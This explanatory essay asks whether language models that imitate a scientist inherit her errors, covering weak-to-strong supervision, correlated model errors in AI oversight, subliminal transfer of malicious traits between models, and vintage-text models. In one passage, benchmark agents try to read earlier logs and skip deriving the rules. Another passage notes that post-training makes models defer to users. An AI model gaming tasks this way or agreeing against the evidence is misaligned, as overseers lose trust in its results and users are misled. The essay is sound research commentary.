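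One precaution, which researchers call inoculation prompting, is to state in each training prompt that the model should answer as this physicist would, including when she was wrong. A wrong answer is then a sign of accurate imitation rather than of a careless assistant, just as flawed code is harmless when a teacher asks for it. Evans warns that the model can still behave badly when prompts resemble the training examples. A developer who wants a faithful copy needs the mistakes to appear when the model speaks as the physicist, but would still have to check that they don't appear when a student asks the same model an ordinary physics question.

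## Strong models trained by weaker teachers, from 2023

When a developer fine-tunes a language model on a physicist's answers, the model may already have learned more physics than she knew. If it learned in pretraining that a theory she rejected is correct, training on her answers could teach it to repeat her error. But her answers might instead only show the model what task to do, and it could then do the task better than she did.

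OpenAI researchers tested this with a small language model in place of the expert and a large one as the copy. They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For each task, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,

1. fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on questions with correct answers,
2. had the teacher answer new questions, some of which it got wrong,
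3. fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, and
4. fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the score the student could hope to reach, called the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling the student had recovered:

(student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

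The students usually outperformed their teachers, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family of 2023, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
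| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest teachers, sometimes more than 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | Training the student on the replies beforehand, without the ratings |

The weakest result was on reward modelling, which means predicting people's preferences. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so this task was the closest to how they use human judgment in practice. The "correct" answers were also human ratings, so even a student that recovered the whole gap could have inherited the raters' biases.

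The share recovered doesn't show how many errors a student inherited. Suppose a teacher gets 40 of 100 true-or-false questions wrong and its student gets 28 wrong. The student may have copied 28 of the teacher's errors and added none, or copied 20 and added 8 of its own. They would agree on 88 questions in the first case and 72 in the second. A student that was always right would agree with the teacher only on the 60 questions the teacher got right. Burns and colleagues measured this agreement and found it was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors.

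### Learning the task before the errors

With unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student copy its teacher exactly, but the students in these experiments had limited data and trained only briefly. They often seemed to learn the task, with help from their pretraining, before they learned the teacher's particular mistakes.

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on reward modelling. But the researchers could find the peak only by checking the student against correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for a task that people can't judge. Stopping when the student best matched further answers from the teacher recovered about 10 points less of the gap on the language tasks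 than stopping at the peak.

Another remedy was to change the loss. In simplified form, the new loss is

(1 − α) × (loss on the teacher's answer) + α × (loss on the student's own answer),

where the student's own answer is the one it currently considers most likely, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the teacher's answer is "false" and the student leans towards "true", this loss is smallest when the student gives "true" a probability of α. At α = 0 the student has to agree with the teacher, but at α = 0.75 it can keep its own answer.

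With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this change raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. The change helped less, or did some harm, when the two models were similar in size. It also rewards confidence whether or not the student is right, so a student that learned a common misconception in pretraining could keep it even when the teacher's answer was correct.

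### Errors that are easy to copy

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspected that a small language model's errors are hard for another model to predict. They tested this by comparing teachers that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. The student scored much higher than its teacher when wrong answers were inserted at random in place of correct ones, but it barely improved on a teacher built so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly.

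In a more extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to the text of each question, so the student could match the teacher just by repeating it. Ordinary training then recovered 0.2% of the gap and the confidence method 4.6%, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original questions.

Human errors may be easy for language models to copy, because pretraining gives the models practice at predicting people's mistakes but no comparable practice at predicting a small language model's. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that a future model might imitate its human supervisors' errors more readily than their student models imitated a small model's. The result would be the human simulator that Christiano and his colleagues described. The danger may be greatest when the expert is famous, because the model has already read about that expert's errors.

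The results may also be too optimistic because the models had probably seen people doing similar tasks in their pretraining text. An image experiment avoided this problem by using a student that had been pretrained on unlabeled images. The teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, so the student still recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

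### What disagreement with the teacher can show

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain mathematically how a student can improve on its teacher. They consider tasks where each answer is a number, and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

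where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's after training.

For example, suppose a teacher estimates how well molecules dissolve and overestimates every one by 3. It also adds 4 if the molecule's name has an even number of letters and subtracts 4 if the number is odd, and half the molecules fall into each group. Its estimates are therefore off by 7 or −1, and its average squared error is (49 + 1) ÷ 2 = 25. A student trained on these estimates, with no information about names or anything related to them, can't represent the name-based error, even though that error is as consistent as the other. It therefore inherits only the overestimate of 3. Its average squared error is 9, and its misfit (the average squared difference between its estimates and the teacher's) is 16, which add up to the teacher's 25.

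The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answers and that it matches the teacher as closely as it can. It also assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, so a weighted average of any two of them is also one it can learn. This is true, for example, when developers train only the last layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still roughly holds if the student can only come close to the truth and has a limited number of examples. In their experiments with artificial data and real molecules, the gain was very close to the misfit.

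Disagreement alone doesn't show that a student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the disagreement between them corresponded to how much accuracy the student had lost. So if a copy disagrees with the physicist who taught it, the formula can't show which of them is wrong without separate reason to think the copy can represent the truth.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, though with an unusual training method. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of a convex set and find that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to the teacher's average prediction. Goldberg's equations similarly beat his psychologists by averaging out the inconsistency in their judgments.

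Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in one simplified type of network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), however, finds that in linear models, a student may discard useful information to match a teacher that cannot represent part of the truth.

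### Teachers with consistent errors

Cows are usually photographed in pasture and camels in desert. A teacher trained on such photographs may rely on the background and mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what students learn from teachers with this kind of bias.

They found that, with enough examples, the student always improves on the teacher if unusual photographs make up the same share of both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student may not improve however many examples it gets, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. If 5% of the teacher's photographs were unusual, this square would be 0.01 for a student with 15% and 0.16 for one with 45%. Showing the student more cows in deserts therefore does not reliably fix the problem, because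 the biased teacher labels those photographs too.

Liu and colleagues had more success retraining the student on only the examples it was most confident about, which helped across ten pairs of models. But in their theory, they assume that both models could learn the task perfectly from enough data, and that the teacher is biased because it has seen too few unusual cases. The theory therefore doesn't cover an expert who would make the same error however many cases she saw.

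A developer with several flawed teachers also has to decide how much to rely on each. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that knowing the teachers' accuracy is not enough, because a student filters out some errors and inherits others in full. They construct two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A less accurate teacher can be the better one if the student cannot represent most of its errors.

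Comparing the teachers can't reveal an error they share. If two physicists estimate a quantity as 12 and 14, their answers differ by 2 whether the true value is 13 or 20. Li and Cai show that a developer can make up for this with some correct answers. The number needed depends on what the teachers' answers leave unresolved, not on the student's complexity. Their results apply to linear students, so they may not hold for a fully fine-tuned language model.

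### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use language models to write training data for other models or to grade their answers. This works best if the models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found in 180 training runs that student models gained more from teachers whose mistakes were less like their own. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right.

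*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question wrongly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute, since two good models may both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Even so, a pool of models from several companies may be less able to outvote an error than the number of companies suggests.

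Shared mistakes also distort grading. Goel and colleagues tested models on a set of difficult questions. A small Qwen model got 41% right and a larger Llama model got 51% right when they chose from a list of answers. A large Qwen model then graded their written answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of the Llama model's.

### Subliminal learning

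Language models can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

In one experiment, researchers gave a copy of a language model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They removed anything that didn't fit a strict format, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the student then named the owl as its favourite animal. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers were also more likely to give such answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Brodsky reports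 in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems.

A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its liking for owls depends on the first weight, and the numbers it produces depend on the sum of both. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight, and therefore the sum, by 1. The student starts with the original weights and learns to match the teacher's numbers. Standard training changes both weights equally, so each rises by 0.5, and the student gains half as much liking for owls as the teacher did, without seeing any data about animals. If the numbers depended only on other weights, the same training would not change the student's liking for owls.

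Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. In their experiments, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another model, OLMo.

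In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger but isn't necessary for it. They trained many small models on number lists and counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group. In the Pythia family, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher passed this test, and the median increase in their probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

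Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to a few places in the lists where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. Shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect in earlier experiments, but Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number appeared and still preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Zhao and Zhong found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) that students sometimes develop preferences that are similar to the teacher's but not the same.

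### Why human teachers are different

Cloud's proof doesn't apply to a human expert, because she shares no base model with the system that imitates her. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model trained only on the physicist's tables of measurements would acquire her hostility to a new theory. Her data could still reveal her views in ordinary ways, such as through her choice of experiments. A model might also recognise her from her notes and adopt her persona, much as the models trained on obsolete bird names adopted a nineteenth-century one.

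Subliminal learning becomes a risk again if developers have a language model summarise the physicist's letters or write extra examples in her style, and then train another copy of the same base model on the results. The copy could pick up traits of the model that prepared the data, and an investigator might mistake them for the physicist's. Preparing the data with an unrelated model should reduce this risk, though Tang's results suggest it may not remove it. The investigator could also have the same model prepare another physicist's letters, and check whether a copy trained on those shows the same trait.

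## Whether a copied scientist would accept a new theory

A language model trained on the physicist's papers would repeat her objections to the theory she rejected. A student might then show the model the experiments that settled the question. Some scientists in her position changed their minds and others never did, so a faithful copy might accept the theory or keep rejecting it.

### How scientists have responded

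Max Planck, whose work in 1900 began quantum physics, wrote late in life that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. He had once opposed a new theory himself. In 1905 Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets of energy, later called photons. *From the Light Quantum to the Photon* (2026) lists Planck among the leading physicists who doubted that the packets were real while the evidence for them grew. Robert Millikan was another, although his measurements had confirmed Einstein's formula for how light knocks electrons out of metal.

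Niels Bohr also resisted the idea of photons. In 1924 he and two colleagues proposed a theory that kept light as a wave, but only by giving up exact conservation of energy in individual atomic events. Experiments contradicted the theory in 1925, and Bohr abandoned it the same year. A model trained only on what he had published up to 1924 would have learned his opposition to photons, but not how readily he would drop it.

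In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated from the heat flowing out of the ground that the Earth was between 20 and 400 million years old, and by 1897 he had narrowed this to between 20 and 40 million. The modern figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior as slowly as it does through solid rock. John Perry, his former assistant, pointed out in 1895 that the Earth could be far older if heat moved more easily deep inside it. Physicists later found that radioactivity also produces heat underground. Kelvin died in 1907 without publicly withdrawing his estimate. A copy of him could do the calculation perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, because the error was in a premise.

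Scientists can accept an experiment's result and still keep the theory it contradicts. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists, including Michelson, concluded that the ether's effects must be hidden. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether become shorter, which would cancel the expected signal.

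Einstein, the most famous expert to resist quantum mechanics, rejected less of it than people often suppose. He accepted that its predictions were accurate and nominated two of its founders for the Nobel Prize, but he denied that it gives a complete description of an individual particle. He hoped for a deeper theory in which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and distant objects can't influence each other instantly. He died in 1955, before experiments starting in the 1970s ruled out such theories, at least under standard assumptions. A persona of Einstein that called the predictions of quantum mechanics false would be making a mistake he didn't make.

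Planck's remark is a poor guide to how most scientists behave. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull and colleagues examined how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's theory. Those who still rejected evolution ten years after Darwin published his theory were older on average. But among those who accepted it, age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how long they took.

The death of a leading scientist can change a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. Outsiders published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader, whether or not that leader would have resisted them.

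If students and grant committees could keep consulting a copy of a leading scientist after she retired or died, her opinions might continue to discourage newcomers. Her successors could retrain the copy or switch it off, but they would first have to decide that she was wrong.

### Copying conclusions and copying changes of mind

How an expert would revise her conclusions depends on how much weight she gives to new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the ideal:

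new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false.

Suppose the physicist gives a theory odds of 1 to 1,000, and several independent experiments then each favour it by 10 to 1. Her odds should rise to 1 to 100 after the first experiment, 1 to 10 after the second, and 1 to 1 after the third. In base-10 logarithms, her odds start at −3 and each experiment adds 1.

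One copy might halve the logarithmic weight of the evidence, so that each experiment adds only 0.5. That copy would need six experiments to reach even odds. Another copy might give the theory a probability of zero. No experiment could change its answer, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

| Experiments | Full weight | Half weight | No initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
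| 3 | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% | 0% |
| 9 | more than 99.9% | 97% | 0% |

The three copies are almost impossible to tell apart before the first experiment. If they answered according to these probabilities, an investigator would have to ask either of the first two about a thousand times to expect one reply in favour of the theory. The investigator would learn much more by describing three experiments to the copies and asking again.

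Giving experiments less weight isn't always a fault, though. Suppose the physicist thinks there is a 5% chance that all the experiments share a flaw that would produce the same results even if the theory were false. Suppose also that a true theory would certainly produce these results. Without the flaw, a false theory would produce three favourable results only 0.1% of the time. With the possible flaw included, the figure is

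0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%.

Three favourable results then multiply the odds by slightly less than 20, and further experiments with the same apparatus could never raise them above about 1 to 50. The physicist would be right to remain unconvinced until someone tried a different kind of experiment. A copy might learn that repeating the experiment doesn't persuade her without learning why, so it might also dismiss the new kind of experiment that would have changed her mind.

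The starting odds also depend on what she already believes. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes judging a new theory partly by how well it fits established ones. By this standard, someone who relied on the physics of 1900 would have strongly disfavoured general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Someone who relied on special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, would have favoured it. Two copies of the same physicist, one trained on her work up to 1900 and the other on her work up to 1914, could therefore respond very differently to the same evidence.

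An AI copy of a scientist could learn something about how she revises her beliefs from letters in which she admits a mistake. But a scientist who publishes thousands of statements may reverse herself on only a few questions, and the letters may leave out much of what persuaded her. The copy would probably have to infer the rest from how other scientists change their minds.

### The dispute over imitating months of learning

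People can't weigh the evidence for a theory until they understand it, and learning to think in unfamiliar concepts can take months. Users of the forum LessWrong have argued at length about whether imitation can capture such learning. The main participants are Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who trained as a physicist, and Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI relies on imitating people faithfully.

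Byrnes thinks that a language model can imitate how people work things out over seconds, but not how they do so over weeks and months. He illustrates this with AlphaZero, the chess-playing relative of AlphaGo Zero. Suppose developers stopped AlphaZero's self-play training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and trained a general-purpose network on complete records of its improvement up to that point. Byrnes is confident that this network, with its own weights fixed, could not continue the improvement to 3500.

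Wyeth at first agreed. He changed his answer when he realised that Byrnes meant to include future imitation methods, although he thought the network might have to play about as many games as AlphaZero. The writer Gwern Branwen described how a language model could do something similar in text, by writing out board positions, estimating their value, looking several moves ahead and correcting its estimates. But his version also uses the corrected estimates to update the model's weights. Byrnes had no particular objection, because his point was that something has to change the weights.

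Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as imitation. Wyeth imagines developers taking a system that can already keep learning and training it to learn the way a particular person does. Byrnes grants that this could work in principle if the system can represent that person's way of learning. But if another objective, such as a reward, drives the later learning, he does not consider the system a pure imitator.

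In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a commenter named Alex objects that a model can write notes to itself. A language model processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass the early layers can't use the later layers' results. Notes get around this limit because they become input to the early layers on the next pass. Alex suggests that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself.

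Byrnes replies that the model still has to understand its notes in a single pass. Some ideas depend on others. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding how to multiply matrices. He argues that if a subject requires more of these successive steps than the model has layers, no notes will be clear enough. Alex accepts that current models are bad at this and that training might be a very inefficient way to fix it, but thinks larger models might still manage it.

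Another commenter points to a method from the company Sakana AI that turns a document directly into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of learning he means. Even if such methods work, a system could learn a new theory much faster or more slowly than the physicist would have. If it eventually accepted the theory, that would then be weak evidence about whether she would have.

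### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did four years later. A 2026 proposal called the Einstein Test would turn this idea into a general procedure:

1. Developers submit their system, and a committee then chooses a past breakthrough.
2. The committee gives the system the knowledge available just before that breakthrough and describes the problems scientists faced, without hinting at which clues turned out to matter.
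3. The system can ask for experimental results, and a team of experts supplies them if the experiment was possible at the time.
4. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

The procedure needs a model whose training text doesn't contain the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's version. Hla's model, GPT-1900, was trained on text written before 1900. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared GPT-1900 with their own TypewriterLM and with a larger model, talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie on text from before 1931 and described it in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

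| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Harder school science questions | Earlier events recalled with the right year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |

The science questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. A modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. A model at GPT-1900's level would be very unlikely to discover general relativity, whether or not it had inherited the assumptions of physicists in 1900.

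These scores may underestimate the vintage models somewhat, because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test, on everyday situations, in older prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while the modern model's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

The supply of old text also limits how good such models can be. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and much of the text came from scanned pages with garbled words. In their experiments, models learned only about 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. There is also little old physics to learn from. Royal Society papers make up just 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although its books include some science too. Both models learned mainly from English text, while Einstein and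 Planck published mostly in German.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem of size with a model of only 110 million parameters, trained on text in which the Sun goes round the Earth. The model sometimes produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but it couldn't sustain a consistent explanation over several sentences, so these statements are poor evidence that it was reasoning towards a new theory. Such statements also became less common after further training on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre.

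### Leaks from the future

A vintage model can also succeed because later text got into its training data. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Talkie's developers used a program to filter out such text, but the model still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to publications that the catalogue dated by the year their series began.

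Such leaks were rare for the events Luo and colleagues tested. Even by their more lenient standard, no model correctly described more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. But even rare leaks could invalidate an Einstein Test, because one modern footnote about curved space might let the model recall the theory instead of discovering it. Luo and colleagues also point out that a model could absorb later social values without knowing any later events, which would be harder to detect.

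Modern knowledge can also leak in during post-training. To turn talkie into a chatbot, its builders used examples from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but also had one modern Claude model judge its answers and another hold conversations with it. They acknowledge this gave it some modern habits. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, therefore doesn't consider the chat version entirely pure. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building every training answer from words in old documents, though modern models still helped write and select the examples.

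Researchers can instead use a modern model but disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted existing ideas. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether. In another, Dan Shechtman reported a new kind of crystal, and the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling insisted it was a combination of ordinary crystals.

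With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name but kept the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. It still always recognised relativity, because of a distinctive formula, but its accuracy on the crystals fell from 100% to 50%.

A modern model that prefers Einstein's theory to Lorentz's may therefore be recalling which one was later accepted. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because the model's accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two episodes that the researchers had invented. The names in those episodes must have raised its accuracy in some other way.

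Researchers can avoid relying on history by testing AI systems in an invented world with its own laws. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* recommends this alongside the historical tests. It argues that if AI systems find simple theories in artificial worlds but not in ours, one possible reason is that the theories still missing from physics are too complicated or too hard to test. In June 2026, the British research agency ARIA (2026) described a benchmark of this kind, in which AI agents look for the hidden rules of simulated worlds. Information leaked even there. When old logs were visible in early runs, agents sometimes tried to inspect earlier attempts instead of working out the rules themselves.

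### Inventing a theory and accepting one

All these tests require a copy to discover a theory, while the student asks only whether the physicist's copy would accept one. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 would have invented general relativity, but many accepted it later. A model that fails an Einstein Test may therefore be no more resistant to new ideas than those physicists were.

Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) is mainly about invention. He argues that language models lack a mechanism for proposing new explanations, although AI is increasingly good at finding patterns in data and drawing logical conclusions. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so few observations to work from. Even if Zahavy is right, a model could still recognise a good explanation when someone else proposes it.

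In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compares current models to obedient students who can answer hard questions but don't ask whether everyone is wrong. He bases this partly on his own experience of excelling at school but struggling, as a doctoral student, to question what he had learned. He wants tests of whether a model will challenge its training data. However, a model that never does this unprompted might still abandon a belief when a user shows it good evidence. It might also abandon the belief when the evidence is bad, if post-training has taught it to agree with users.

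Talkie has absorbed some assumptions of its period. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicted that people in 2026 would cross the Atlantic by steamship in ten days. When asked, it also predicted that there would be no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer included a warning about tensions in Europe. But it made these forecasts without later evidence, and many well-informed people in 1930 would have made similar ones.

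The model also has some ability to use ideas from outside its training text. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models several example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, but performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign to decode the message. These results are compatible with both sides of the dispute over learning, since Byrnes would expect success on such small steps and Alex could point to the improvement with size.

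Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question about general relativity but don't report a test of it. His version wouldn't work with Talkie, because general relativity was well known by 1930. Talkie would be better suited to a test of whether it accepts a new theory. For example, the test could use Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, which most geologists rejected in 1930. In the 1960s, researchers found matching patterns of magnetism in the rock on either side of underwater ridges, which suggested that new sea floor was spreading outwards from the ridges.

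An investigator could ask talkie about Wegener's theory, describe the magnetic patterns in terms a geologist of 1930 would understand, and ask again. Some trials should use altered evidence, such as patterns that don't match, which ought to persuade the model much less. If the model came to favour the theory with both the real and the altered evidence, it would be deferring to the questioner. If it rejected the theory both times, the investigator would need to check that it had understood the evidence before concluding that it resists new evidence. The investigator should also test the original pretrained model, since post-training could have changed how readily the chatbot agrees.

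### Learning from results

Silver and Sutton propose to remedy the assumptions that imitators inherit by letting AI systems test ideas against the world, with rewards based on measurements such as a patient's heart rate. AlphaGo Zero could learn from the results of millions of games played under known rules.

Physics rarely offers so much feedback. When Einstein finished general relativity, the main observation in its favour was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers first measured the bending of starlight by the Sun four years later. A system could learn much faster in a simulator, but one written by physicists in 1900 would have followed Newton's laws and rewarded answers that agreed with them. Contact with the world can correct a shared assumption only if the reward isn't itself based on that assumption.

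Researchers also disagree about how much language models learn from rewards. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of this is

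1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. With one attempt at each, its average score is 1.5%. With 256 attempts at each, it has about a 99% chance of solving the first and a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of about 96%. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate on the first problem to 60% but reduce its rate on the second to zero. The trained model would then average 30% with one attempt at each, but only about 50% with 256.

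Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given more. They concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely instead of adding new ones.

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports a different result after much longer training on a wider range of problems. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt. This is good evidence that long training can extend what a model does in practice, but the original model might still have had a small chance of solving those problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, and one with a much lower success rate would usually fail all 256 times.

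Training on outcomes could help a copy accept a correct theory even if it only strengthens answers the model could already give. Suppose the physicist's copy favours the theory in 3 replies out of 10. Lowering the temperature would remove those replies, but training on outcomes would make them more common if a reliable check showed they were correct. If the copy favoured the theory in only one reply in a billion, it would probably never produce such a reply during training, so there would be nothing to reward. That copy would be in much the same position as the earlier copy that gave the theory no probability, unless training could first reward smaller steps towards the theory.

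A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a programming language such as Lean, but physics usually lacks this kind of check. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle solved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean. The computer couldn't check whether the proof answered the question Erdős had intended, because his wording was ambiguous, so mathematicians had to settle that. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. He added that others had already proved similar results by similar methods.

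This result is correct and the systems couldn't simply have copied it, but they didn't have to give up a mathematical belief or invent a new way of thinking to reach it. In the discussion of his post, Byrnes says that mathematicians seem to agree that language models haven't yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That judgment is about the models of early 2026 and may not hold for later ones. Wolf had already predicted in his essay that AI would soon find unusually elegant proofs. He said he wouldn't count them as breakthroughs like Einstein's, for which he would want something closer to a new field of mathematics.

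Developers could give the copy of the physicist similar training on the results of experiments, and it might then accept the theory she rejected. But the training would also change how the copy responds to evidence, so its answer would no longer be a good guide to whether she would have changed her mind.
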